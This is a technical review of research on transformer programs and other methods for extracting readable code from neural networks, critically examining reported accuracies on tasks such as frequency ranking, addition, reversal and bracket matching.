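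Friedman and colleagues expected score-based attention to make programs longer, because each query needs an ordering of all the keys instead of a single match. But when Lai-Dang and colleagues replaced predicates entirely with scores, the line count on this task fell from 1,334 to 962, and accuracy fell to 74.15%. Leaving the attention scores out of the line count would explain why it decreased.

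Even by this measure, the reduction is hard to attribute to a particular change. Every modified version has between 850 and 1,028 lines, so the baseline looks unusually long. Lai-Dang and colleagues note that length can vary significantly between training runs on the same task.

### The 2026 reimplementation

Lee and colleagues built their own version of Adaptive Transformer Programs and tested it on frequency ranking. They also tried raising and lowering the temperature in three cycles, and they trained the original method on more data. All models had four layers, each with 16 heads and two lookup tables, and were trained for 250 epochs.

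| Training recipe | Range over five seeds (%) | Mean token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, 20,000 examples requested | 80.90–82.40 | 81.78 |
| Adaptive Transformer Programs, reimplemented | 60.13–68.91 | 64.98 |
| Three temperature cycles | 47.63–59.33 | 55.38 |
| Original method, 50,000 examples requested | 68.01–70.11 | 69.16 |

The adaptive version scored lower than the original method on every seed, by almost 17 points on average. This is strong evidence that the reimplementation failed, but weaker evidence against the published method. If the three changes had no effect, accuracy should have stayed near 82%. A drop this large suggests that the method is fragile or that the two implementations differ in some important way.

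There are several possible explanations. Lee and colleagues used more layers and heads than the 2025 search covered, and they modified the embeddings for both categorical and numerical variables. The 2025 paper is also unclear about its training scheme. The main text describes a shift from softmax to sparsemax, but a formula in the appendix sets the blend to pure sparsemax at high temperatures and pure softmax at low ones. The hyperparameter list omits the temperatures at which the shift begins and ends, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose them.

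### More data and more ties

Requesting 50,000 examples instead of 20,000 increased the training set from 16,200 to 40,500, but mean accuracy fell by more than 12 points. More examples from the same distribution would not normally lower accuracy. Sochirca and colleagues saw no such decline. Their accuracy was 80.5% with 20,000 examples, 81.7% with 50,000 and 81.2% with 100,000.

A difference in scoring could explain the conflict. If a program with 81.78% token accuracy predicted all the filler correctly, its accuracy on the real entries alone would be about 70%, close to the 69.16% measured with more data. The program that Lee and colleagues trained on extra ties has no label for filler, so at least one of their datasets handled unused positions differently. It is unknown whether the 50,000-example dataset did too.

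An earlier error analysis had found that failures often involved ties, so the researchers next tried adding more ties, aiming for 40% of examples to have at least three symbols tied for the highest count. The soft model reached 57.60% sequence accuracy, compared with 16.45% for the earlier hard model.

The error analysis was a weak reason to focus on ties, though. About 95% of seven-value inputs contain a tie, so most failures would involve ties even if ties caused none of them.

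The improvement is also hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues changed several things at once. They requested 100,000 examples instead of 20,000, removed inputs with one or two values, and raised the number of values each variable can take from 8 to 9. They don't report a matching score for the extracted program, which could be far lower, as it was for some seeds on double histogram.

The test set also contained the extra ties, and some of these inputs are easy. In an input with three, four or five values, at least three symbols can tie for the highest count only if every value is different. The right answer is then the input itself, so a program can solve [2, 0, 5], for example, by copying it. If the sampler used each length from three to seven equally often, about two-thirds of the added examples could be solved by copying.

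The solver found that the program trained on extra ties fails at every input length from two to six values. Training had included all of these lengths except two. The solver accepted any order for tied symbols and required only that each symbol appear once and that counts never increase along the list. Wrong tie-breaks therefore can't explain these failures, and the program still makes more basic mistakes in listing symbols or ordering them by count.

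## Adding numbers

The original 2023 suite had no arithmetic. Oosterlaar and colleagues, a student team at TU Delft, added addition in 2024 because transformers often do badly at it, and they hoped readable programs would help explain why. The model reads two whole numbers with a plus sign between them and outputs the sum. No number has more than two digits, yet the best baseline in the 2026 audit gets fewer than 3% of sums completely right.

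### Two faults in the data generator

For 19 + 22, the input is a start marker followed by 1, 9, +, 2 and 2. The correct output is 4, then 1, then filler. Lee and colleagues found two faults in the code that generates these examples when they took it over. The code stored each answer as a single token, so 41 was one symbol instead of two digits. It also limited the second number to one digit, although the task allows two.

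With both faults, the task was much smaller than the students' description suggests. Sums could not exceed 108, so the program had at most 109 labels to choose from. There were 1,100 possible inputs, counting 7 and 07 as different inputs, compared with 12,100 after the correction. Oosterlaar and colleagues had concluded that transformer programs add about as well as small standard transformers trained on a similar amount of data. That comparison would have to be repeated on the corrected task.

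### Hint letters

A second version of the task puts a letter before each digit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, used such letters to help standard transformers match digits with the same place value. In their format, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1. To add the units, the model can search for the letter b instead of working out each digit's position.

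Oosterlaar and colleagues describe putting a letter before each digit to mark its column, even when the numbers differ in length, so 31 + 456 becomes b3c1 + a4b5c6. In the audit's version, the letters start from a at the left of each number. The sum 9 + 99 becomes a9 + a9b9, and its answer, 108, becomes a1b0c8, so the three units digits are labeled a, b and c. The letters still show how long each number is, because only numbers with more than one digit contain a b, but they no longer reliably mark columns.

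### Carries and columns that sum to nine

A column's own two digits usually determine whether it sends a carry to the next column.

| Sum of the column's two digits | Does it send a carry to the left? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Never |
| 9 | Only if it receives a carry |
| 10 to 18 | Always |

Changing one digit of the input by 1 can change every digit of a sum. In 47 + 52, the units add up to 9, so there is no carry. The tens also add up to 9, and the answer is 99. In 47 + 53, the units add up to 10, and the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10. This produces another carry, so the answer is 100.

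Longer numbers can have several columns in a row that sum to nine. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a standard one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. The model handled 45 + 55 = 100 well but was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry has to pass through two such columns. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the whole chain of carries before it outputs anything. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), treats a column that sums to nine as uncertain until the next lower column resolves it.

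In a two-digit sum, a carry can pass through only the tens column, and only when the tens digits add up to 9. If the digits are random, the tens add up to 9 in 10% of sums and the units produce a carry in 45%, so both happen in 4.5%. A program that got only these sums wrong would answer 95.5% correctly. Even a program that never carried from the units to the tens would get 55% right.

The answer's format adds another difficulty. The first digit always goes directly after the start marker, so the units digit is in the second position for 99 but the third for 100. A program therefore has to compute the length of the sum before it can place the units digit.

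### A reference program

Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding n-digit numbers follows the table above. It first pairs the two digits in each column and uses a lookup table to classify the column as blocking, sending or passing on a carry. Over the next n layers, it passes the carries from right to left. A final layer adds each column's incoming carry to its digit sum. The program uses n + 2 layers with one categorical head each, or four layers for two-digit numbers.

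The largest models in the audit's main grid also have four layers, enough for this method. However, the reference program pads both numbers to n digits and always outputs n + 1 digits, so its answer to 47 + 52 is 099. This fixed format removes the need to work out where each digit goes, which the trained models have to do. The program therefore shows that four layers are enough for the arithmetic, but not that they are enough for the exact task given to the trained models.

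Longer numbers can probably be added with fewer than n + 2 layers, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that n + 2 is the minimum. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't sum to nine. If the numbers were written units first and heads could read only earlier positions, as on the bracket tasks, one categorical head could find that column in one step. Standard transformers can also learn to carry in few layers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that the first layer of a two-layer model mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention decides where a carry is needed, and its feed-forward network adds the carry.

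### Why 75% token accuracy can mean almost no correct sums

Without hints, the best audited baseline has a token accuracy of 75.12% and a sequence accuracy of 2.73%. Three of the five seeds got no sums completely right. With hints, the best baseline has a token accuracy of 91.52% and a sequence accuracy of 39.66%, with sequence accuracy ranging from 24.0% to 39.7% across seeds.

Much of the token accuracy comes from filler. In the output for 19 + 22, only two of the five scored positions hold digits. Across random inputs, about half of the scored positions are filler, whatever the lengths of the two numbers. If the best baseline without hints gets all the filler right, it gets about half of the digits right. With hints, digits make up about 28% of the scored positions, because the answer's letters also count. If the model gets all the letters and filler right, it gets about 70% of the digits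 right.

The hints therefore seem to help, but much less than one might think from the jump in sequence accuracy. Oosterlaar and colleagues had found, to their surprise, that larger models did better without hints. That result is hard to interpret because of the faults in the generator.

The scores of zero are also surprising, since a program that ignored every carry would still get about 30% of two-digit sums right (0.55 × 0.55) and 55% of the shorter ones. The best baseline's scores may help explain them. Inputs have four or five scored positions on average, depending on how often each length occurs, and the baseline gets about a quarter of them wrong. That is only about one error per input, but 97% of its answers contain an error, so most failed answers must have exactly one. The program may be making the same kind of mistake on almost every input. Columns that sum to nine are far too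 rare to be the main cause.

### Rebalancing the training data

Lee and colleagues next changed how often each combination of lengths appeared in the data. Pairs of one-digit numbers made up 25% of examples, pairs of two-digit numbers 55%, and the two mixed combinations 10% each. Sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48% without hints and from 39.66% to 65.20% with them. The final recipes raised it to 76.30% and 84.22%, respectively.

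| Version and recipe | Heads per layer | Lookup tables per layer | Examples requested | Epochs | Sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints, baseline | 16 | 2 | 20,000 | 250 | 2.73 |
| No hints, rebalanced lengths | 16 | 2 | 50,000 | 250 | 58.48 |
| No hints, final recipe | 24 | 8 | 50,000 | 150 | 76.30 |
| Hints, baseline | 16 | 8 | 20,000 | 250 | 39.66 |
| Hints, rebalanced lengths | 16 | 8 | 50,000 | 250 | 65.20 |
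| Hints, final recipe | 24 | 8 | 50,000 | 500 | 84.22 |

All of these models have four layers. Both versions got a larger dataset along with the new lengths, and the version without hints also went from 13 to 16 values per variable. These changes may account for part of the gains. The final recipes then added heads and changed the length of training, and the version without hints also got more lookup tables. The gains are large, but the experiments don't show how much each change contributed.

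The rebalanced data also allowed repeats, and the same input could appear in both the training and test sets. If 81% of the examples went into training, as in the frequency ranking task, more than 90% of test inputs would also have appeared in the training set. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the models fit sums they have already seen. Even so, 76.30% is low, because a lookup table of the training data would score higher.

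Three other experiments used data with a more even mix of carries. Their token accuracies aren't comparable with the baselines above because they also used three-layer models and a different format. Training on this data without either of the techniques below gave an average of 91.61% over five seeds. Position coupling, which gives related digits the same position number, scored slightly lower, at 90.87%. Entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss based on how evenly the model spreads probability over its options, reached 93.03%. It helped three seeds and hurt two, and those runs also trained for twice as many epochs and on more data.

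### Errors that remain

The final program without hints gives 31 for 19 + 22. It gets the units digit right but leaves out the carry, so the tens digit is 3 instead of 4. The carry is an ordinary one, since neither column sums to nine.

For 9 + 99, the final program with hints answers 107 instead of 108. It gets the hundreds and tens digits right, even though the carry has to pass through the tens column, which sums to nine. The error is in the units digit, which does not depend on a carry. The misaligned letters may have contributed to it, since the two 9s in the units column have different letters, but Lee and colleagues did not trace the cause.

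The program without hints also fails on at least one sum of two one-digit numbers. Only 100 such sums exist, and they make up a quarter of the rebalanced data, so the training set would contain about a hundred copies of each. A shortage of examples therefore can't explain this failure. The training method is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues' record of one addition run shows how much accuracy can be lost between the soft model and the final program.

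### Losing accuracy on the way to code

This run, described earlier, used a model with four layers, each with 24 heads and eight lookup tables. The soft model reached its highest score, 90.50%, at epoch 71, but the program extracted from that checkpoint scored 14.16%. The final model scored 56.12% after 500 epochs.

Extracting the program at epoch 71 lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. The weights did not change, so the whole drop came from replacing mixtures with single choices. The model has 128 heads and lookup tables. If restricting each one to a single choice spoiled 1.5% of answers, independently of the others, only about 14% of answers would survive. The actual errors are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that accuracy can fall this far without any single component failing badly. The program also had the easier test, because its score covers only the answer's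 digits, while the soft model's score includes filler.

Continued training separately lowered accuracy by 34 points from the soft model's peak, as the weights kept changing while the temperature fell. Accuracy fell in a similar way in four of the five double histogram runs.

The two losses can't be summed, because both are measured from the same peak of 90.50%. Annealing made the soft model worse but the extracted program much better. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score would therefore select a worse program if the score came from the soft model. Lee and colleagues evaluate the final checkpoint instead.

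A high soft peak didn't guarantee a good final program either. The best final score in this study, 69.60%, came from a different seed whose soft peak was not the highest. Slower annealing doesn't clearly help, since the program that scored 76.30% came from a model of the same size trained for only 150 epochs. With hints, however, the best program came from a 500-epoch run.

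## Accuracy against standard transformers as inputs grow

Nearly all the scores so far come from inputs of at most eight tokens, or sixteen for the bracket tasks. When the maximum length and vocabulary size are both raised to 16, standard transformers outperform transformer programs on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case. The claim in Friedman and colleagues' abstract that transformer programs perform on par with standard transformers of comparable size therefore does not hold for algorithmic tasks with these larger inputs.

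### What "comparable size" means

Friedman and colleagues searched over the same numbers of layers and heads for both kinds of model. Most other settings differed.

| Setting | Transformer program | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Heads per layer | 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 |
| Width | Depends on the number of variables | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Batch size | 512 | 50 |
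| Epochs | 250 | Up to 100 |
| Model scored | Final model, with all choices fixed | Checkpoint with the best validation accuracy |

Transformer programs and standard transformers have fairly similar widths but differ far more in their number of trainable weights. A transformer program with three layers, eight heads and four feed-forward modules per layer ends with about 220 numbers at each position when k = 8, and about 430 when k = 16. An attention layer in a standard transformer of width 256 normally has four 256 × 256 matrices, or about 262,000 weights. With k = 16, the eight predicates in a transformer program's layer have 2,048 scores in total, plus at most a few hundred for choosing variables.

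The standard models could also train for more steps. With 16,000 examples, 100 epochs in batches of 50 come to 32,000 updates, compared with about 8,000 for a transformer program. But the search covered eight configurations for transformer programs and four for standard models, because it also varied the number of feed-forward modules in the programs.

Checkpoint selection also favours the standard model, but this is hard to avoid because code extracted from a transformer program's early checkpoints can be very inaccurate.

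The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of how much accuracy someone loses by choosing a transformer program with a given number of layers and heads. It doesn't match the two models' number of weights or amount of training, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the constraints.

### Three input sizes

Friedman and colleagues first doubled the maximum input length from 8 to 16, then also doubled the vocabulary, training new models at each size. For reversal and sorting, the number of possible inputs grows enormously, assuming markers take up as many positions as before.

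| Vocabulary | Maximum length | Symbols | Values per input | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 5 | Up to 6 | 19,530 |
| 8 | 16 | 5 | Up to 14 | 7.6 billion |
| 16 | 16 | 13 | Up to 14 | About 4 quadrillion |

The training set may contain most of the possible inputs at the smallest size but contains almost none at the larger sizes, so a model that has learned many special cases loses much of its advantage as inputs grow. The cardinality also rises from 8 to 16 for the longer inputs, which gives each predicate about a trillion times as many possible settings.

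Transformer programs and standard transformers both became less accurate as the inputs grew, but the accuracy of transformer programs fell much more. For both, a larger vocabulary reduced accuracy more than longer inputs did. Standard transformers were more accurate on every task except the histogram tasks.

### Why counting is the exception

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the built-in numerical heads give transformer programs an advantage on histograms. A numerical head adds up the values at matching positions, whereas a standard attention head averages them. If a standard head attends equally to every copy of a symbol and reads a 1 from each, the average is 1 however many copies there are.

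A standard transformer can get around this by attending to the start marker as well. Suppose the value is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. With c copies of the symbol, the average is 1/(c + 1), and a feed-forward layer can convert this back to c. However, high counts become hard to tell apart:

| Count | Numerical head | Standard head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
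| 14 | 14 | 0.067 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.063 |

Longer inputs make the task harder for the standard transformer because the last two averages differ by only 0.004, while the numerical head's outputs always differ by at least 1. The advantage on histograms comes from an operation that the designers supplied, and accuracy fell sharply when they removed it.

### How far each task falls

Two student projects give separate scores for the unmodified method at all three sizes. Sochirca and colleagues used the best 2023 configuration for each task. Menon and Beloglazov say they made their models wider and deeper for larger inputs. Column headings give the vocabulary size, then the maximum length.

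| Task | Study | 8, 8 (%) | 8, 16 (%) | 16, 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.94 |
| Histogram | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
| Double histogram | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.88 | 64.48 | 50.89 |
| Double histogram | Sochirca and colleagues | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 |
| Sorting | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.90 | 91.82 | 79.70 |
| Sorting | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
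| Frequency ranking | Menon and Beloglazov | 72.95 | 72.20 | 54.05 |
| Frequency ranking | Sochirca and colleagues | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |
| Reversal | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.71 | 72.00 | 41.83 |
| Reversal | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |

Menon and Beloglazov say they measured exact-match sequence accuracy, but their ranking score at the smallest size already made this doubtful, and their results at larger sizes add to the doubt. At the hardest setting, their scores for histogram, ranking and reversal are all within 0.3 points of those from Sochirca and colleagues, who reused the 2023 training scripts and so presumably measured token accuracy. Scores this close would be unlikely if one group had scored whole answers and the other individual positions.

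If these are token accuracies, few long answers are completely right. If errors are independent, a model with 79.70% token accuracy would sort about 4% of fourteen-value inputs completely correctly, and one with 88.09% would sort about 17%.

At the hardest setting, the sorting scores differ by more than eight points between the studies. Menon and Beloglazov used one random seed throughout, a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.05, and a final temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.01. If two options' scores differ by 0.2, a temperature of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring option only 88% of the weight, so the choices may still have been quite mixed when training ended.

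A transformer program can trail a standard transformer by more than 50 points only if it scores below 50%. Reversal is the only task in this table where the program scores that low, so it is the most likely source of the gap in the 2023 comparison. If the reversal program in that comparison also scored about 42%, the standard transformer must have scored above 92%.

### Why the tasks fall by different amounts

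The size of the program a task requires doesn't predict how far accuracy falls as inputs grow. In Lee and colleagues' hand-written programs, histogram needs one head and reversal needs two layers with one head each, however long the input is. Accuracy on histogram stays near 100%, and reversal has the lowest score at the largest size. The initialisation experiment suggested that reversal is hard because several parts have to be learned together, and each part has more possible settings at the larger size.

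Reversal accuracy falls partly because guessing gets harder as the vocabulary grows. If input lengths are evenly distributed, a program that copied an arbitrary input value to every position would get about 31% of values right with five symbols and 20% with thirteen. This difference accounts for around 11 of the further 21 to 30 points lost with the larger vocabulary. The correct method for reversing a sequence doesn't depend on which symbols it contains, so the rest of the loss suggests that the trained programs rely on rules tied to particular symbols.

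Moving values is not hard in itself. Sochirca and colleagues trained a one-layer program to shift every value one place to the left and move the first value to the end. It reached 100% accuracy at the standard length of 8. One head matches each position with the next one, and position 7 with position 1. These fixed matches are enough for a full-length input, whereas reversal needs different matches for every length.

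Their other new task was run-length encoding, which turns `aaabcc` into `a3b1c2`. A one-layer program scored 79%. Each entry's place in the output depends on how many runs come before it, which is difficult to work out in one layer. The output can also be twice as long as the input, as when `abc` becomes `a1b1c1`, and the students don't explain how they fit such answers into the available positions.

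Sorting by the one-layer counting method described earlier takes more numerical heads as the vocabulary grows, from four for five symbols to twelve for thirteen. The best 2023 sorting configuration has twelve, spread over three layers, so each would have to count a different symbol, and the method would fail if any one did not. The requirements grow faster in the reference program for ranking, whose lookup table grows roughly as N^V. With N = 16 and fourteen symbols, the table would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries, though other designs grow much more slowly.

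### More training data

Sochirca and colleagues also varied the number of examples they requested. Each figure below is a test accuracy in percent.

| Examples requested | Reversal (8, 16) | Reversal (16, 16) | Sorting (16, 16) | Ranking (16, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 82.1 | 48.7 |
| 10,000 | 55.7 | 32.1 | 88.7 | 49.6 |
| 20,000 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| 50,000 | 75.7 | 54.9 | 88.9 | 50.5 |
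| 100,000 | 78.0 | 51.0 | 89.7 | 50.6 |

More data clearly helped reversal on longer inputs with few symbols. It barely helped ranking, and it helped sorting little beyond 10,000 examples. Smaller differences mean little, because the scores at 20,000 examples differ by up to five points from the same students' scores in the earlier table.

Some of the gain on reversal may come from more training updates rather than from seeing more inputs. If training always lasted 250 epochs, a dataset twenty times as large also gave the model twenty times as many updates, and the temperature fell more slowly from one update to the next. Menon and Beloglazov generated new examples at every epoch, which adds variety without adding updates, and got 72.00% with a nominal 20,000 examples. This was six to nine points above the comparable scores from Sochirca and colleagues. Variety may therefore help, but the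 studies also used different learning rates, and one run is not enough to tell.

### Supplying the counts directly

Menon and Beloglazov tried to improve accuracy on larger inputs by giving the model ready-made counts. Their first addition, PrefixSumCounts, lists how often each symbol has occurred before the current position. Their other addition calculates five statistics:

- the total number of tokens
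- the count of the current symbol
- whether that symbol is the most frequent
- whether it occurs only once
- its share of the input

A learned gate then chooses among these statistics and passes one number to the model.

The prefix counts could help with double histogram. If the current symbol's count so far is zero, this is its first occurrence, and the original RASP solution also marks first occurrences. At the hardest setting, accuracy rose from 50.89% to 98.14%, but the other results make it hard to attribute this gain to the prefix counts.

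| Double histogram setting | Baseline (%) | Prefix counts (%) | Gated statistics (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary 8, length 8 | 99.88 | 97.02 | 97.76 | 82.17 |
| Vocabulary 8, length 16 | 64.48 | 55.56 | 55.23 | 87.78 |
| Vocabulary 16, length 16 | 50.89 | 98.14 | 54.41 | 65.64 |

At length 16 with the smaller vocabulary, the same prefix counts lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and only combining the additions raised it. The unmodified method's double histogram scores can vary by more than 60 points between seeds, so a table with a single run per cell could show differences like these even if the additions had no effect.

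On sorting at length 16 with the smaller vocabulary, all three variants beat the baseline's 91.82% by 3.5 to 4.1 points. On reversal at the same size, all three did worse than the baseline, by 3.8 to 8.0 points.

Menon and Beloglazov report that their improved model matches or beats the baseline in 13 of 15 settings. However, for each setting they pick whichever of the three variants has the best test score. If the additions had no effect, the best of three would still beat the baseline in about 11 of 15 settings on average, and in 13 or more about a quarter of the time.

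### The adaptive method at larger sizes

Lai-Dang and colleagues report that Adaptive Transformer Programs do better on reversal, with 83.11% accuracy at length 16 and 59.35% when the vocabulary also doubled. These scores beat the baselines in the table by at least 11 and 17 points, more than the usual variation between runs on this task. The adaptive models may also have had less data, since the paper lists 10,000 training examples. If the extracted code reproduces the models' answers, which the researchers didn't test, the reversal results are the best evidence that the adaptive method helps.

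On sorting, the adaptive model reached 87.6% at the hardest setting, and Lai-Dang and colleagues say it consistently outperforms standard transformers on this task. If so, the standard transformer would score below 87.6%, and even the original transformer program would beat it, since Sochirca and colleagues got 88.09% with that method. In the 2023 comparison, however, the standard transformer won.

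The two papers list the same width, learning rate, batch size and epoch limit for their standard models, so those settings don't explain the disagreement. It might come from the smaller training set or from a weak set of runs for the standard baseline. Weiss and colleagues, whose hyperparameters both papers adopted, had trained standard two-layer transformers to an average accuracy of 99.8% on sorting. Testing the claim that transformer programs have overtaken standard transformers at sorting therefore requires rerunning both models on the same data.

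### Lengths that never appear in training

All the scores above appear to come from models trained and tested on inputs of the same size. Training a model on short inputs and testing it on longer ones shows whether it has learned a method that carries over to new lengths.

Menon and Beloglazov say they tested their models on larger inputs without retraining them. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their description, in which they resize the model for each setting. A model built with eight position values also cannot represent position 12. The reported scores resemble those of models trained at the larger sizes, and probably came from such models.

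To test unseen lengths, Oosterlaar and colleagues trained on inputs from 1 token up to a maximum of 10, 20, 30 or 40, then tested on inputs 1 to 10 tokens longer than that maximum. For the bracket tasks, they trained at one fixed length and tested at twice that length. They ran each setting five times with the best 2023 configuration.

Histogram programs did about as well on longer inputs as on the training data. Sorting, ranking and double histogram programs generally did better on unseen lengths when training covered a wider range of lengths, and bracket programs did better when the training strings were longer. Reversal programs failed even on their training data at the larger sizes, so the test results don't indicate whether they would generalise. Bracket scores were fairly high throughout, but this is weak evidence of a general method because most labels in long random strings are F,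 which is easy to predict.

Each row of a predicate has its own parameters, which change only when the row's query value appears in the training data. If training inputs end at position 10, the row for position 15 keeps its random starting values and will probably match the wrong key. This is evidence against Oosterlaar and colleagues' suggestion that giving every position its own slot helps the models cope with new lengths.

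This would explain why histogram does so well. Its counting head matches symbols with symbols, and every symbol appears in short inputs too. A head that copies the previous token has to learn "position 5 matches position 4" and "position 6 matches position 5" as separate facts. A programmer could replace all these separate matches in the extracted code with `k_position == q_position - 1`, which works at any length, but the training method cannot represent that rule.

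## Programs recovered by other methods

A transformer program converts exactly into code, but the constraints that allow this also make training unreliable. Three systems from 2026 obtain programs in other ways. The Discrete Transformer also restricts the network, then fits formulas to its parts. D-RASP decompilation starts from an ordinary trained transformer and simplifies it. The third system searches for a program without training a network.

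### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2023 design so that each slot in the residual stream holds an ordinary number. An attention head copies a number from one position. Small feed-forward networks, called sub-MLPs, each read two numbers and return one, and the final answer is a weighted sum of all the numbers. Training lowers a temperature from 10.0 to 0.1 and shifts from softmax to sparsemax, as in Adaptive Transformer Programs.

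To extract code, a script tests whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. PySR, a symbolic regression tool, searches for a short formula that reproduces each sub-MLP's outputs. The script then works backwards from the answer, replacing each component with its rule or formula.

One task asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With simpler names, and with two identical heads merged, the extracted program is:

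```python
previous = shift(x, 1)
mixed = (previous - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56 * mixed + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * previous
```

When multiplied out, this expression is very close to x + previous − 2 × x × previous, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. With the rounded coefficients above, the output is about 0.006 for two 0s, 0.995 for two different bits and −0.014 for two 1s, so rounding the output always gives the right answer.

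These formulas only approximate the network, because PySR fits them to samples of each sub-MLP's behaviour. The lookup tables in transformer programs are exact, but they can't list every input when the variables hold fractions. Fitting formulas makes it possible to extract programs for tasks with such variables.

### Results against MIPS

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the baseline method, MIPS, for recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. MIPS converts the hidden state into whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite-state machine, and then searches for formulas that describe the machine. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve.

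Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Both got 100% on 20 of them, including sums and maximums of neighbouring values, bitwise logic and simulations of simple motion. The Discrete Transformer scored below 100% on the other four.

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100% | 99 |
| Balanced brackets | Below 100% | 98 |
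| Binary division by 3 | Below 100% | 67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | Below 100% | 2 |

These 24 tasks are easier for MIPS than the rest of the benchmark. It solved 21 of them but only 11 of the other 38. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the Discrete Transformer would do on the full benchmark.

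On the four failed tasks, the problem was in training rather than extraction. For division by 3, the network's mean squared training error was 0.220, equivalent to a typical error of 0.469, and the extracted program had the same typical error. The two errors also nearly match on the other three tasks, so the formulas seem to have faithfully reproduced networks that had not fully learned the task.

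The 98% on balanced brackets may also be less impressive than it looks. If the strings were uniformly random, always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues added five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle because it needs a finite set of states. The typical error ranged from 0.0000004 for an exponential moving average to 0.009 for the height of a falling object. The other three tasks, two kinds of drop and a damped oscillator, had errors below 0.001. These errors can't be converted into accuracies, and their size depends on the scale of the values.

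### Fixed lengths and missed solutions

The Discrete Transformer's standard sequences all have ten items, and some of the extracted programs depend on this. The running-total program adds the current value to the value nine positions earlier. This works if the ten inputs come first and the totals follow, because the next input is then nine positions behind the latest total. With twelve inputs, it would be eleven positions behind, and the program would read the wrong value.

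The training set has a million examples, but there are only 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences. On tasks with inputs this short, the network has almost certainly seen every test input during training, so a perfect score shows only that it fitted the task at that length.

Training can also miss a solution that the constraints allow, as it did for reversal. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer model to find the parity of the last three bits (whether an odd number of them are 1s). The first layer could combine two bits, and the second could combine the result with the third. But the typical error was 0.469, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering one half. When each sub-MLP could read three numbers at once, the error fell to about 0.000003.

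On simpler tasks, training was far more reliable than it has been for transformer programs. Zhang and colleagues varied the model size on three tasks. Once the model was large enough, they counted all three seeds as successful in every configuration. The largest models had four layers, each with eight heads and eight sub-MLPs. Extra components mostly duplicated one another and made the code longer. In one case, a small penalty on the output weights shortened a program from 78 lines to 22.

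The constraints can also determine which algorithm the network learns. To find the maximum of two neighbouring values, the usual program computes previous + max(0, x − previous). When the researchers removed the sub-MLPs, an attention head learned to select and copy the larger value instead.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers without special constraints on inputs of up to 50 items, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried up to 108 combinations of layer count, head count, width, learning rate and dropout rate, and kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

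The main obstacle to translating such a model is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to the spread of its entries, so the effect of each entry depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant factor can replace this rescaling without changing the model's answers much. The residual stream then becomes a sum, and each route by which a token or position can influence it gets its own variable.

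The result is a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses the soft attention of standard transformers. If the assumption holds exactly, the program and the model always give the same output. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

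Pruning then removes routes that barely affect the answers. Both programs for finding the most frequent letter shrink to the same three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the input, then output the letter with the largest one. A final stage tries to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with standard operations, such as "match equal tokens".

Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the pruned program makes the same prediction as the original model at every scored position. It succeeded on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks and nine of seventeen formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the formal languages, the model must predict which symbols could come next at each position.

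### A four-line bracket program

One of the shortest programs handles balanced round brackets nested at most four deep. With simpler names, it reads:

```python
shares = aggregate(all_positions_so_far, tokens)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores = project(allowed, identity)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line calculates the separate shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker among the tokens so far. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, dividing by its share converts the other shares into counts. The depth is therefore the opening share minus the closing share, divided by the start marker's share.

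| Input so far | Opening share | Closing share | Start marker's share | Depth | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `()` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | `(` or the end |
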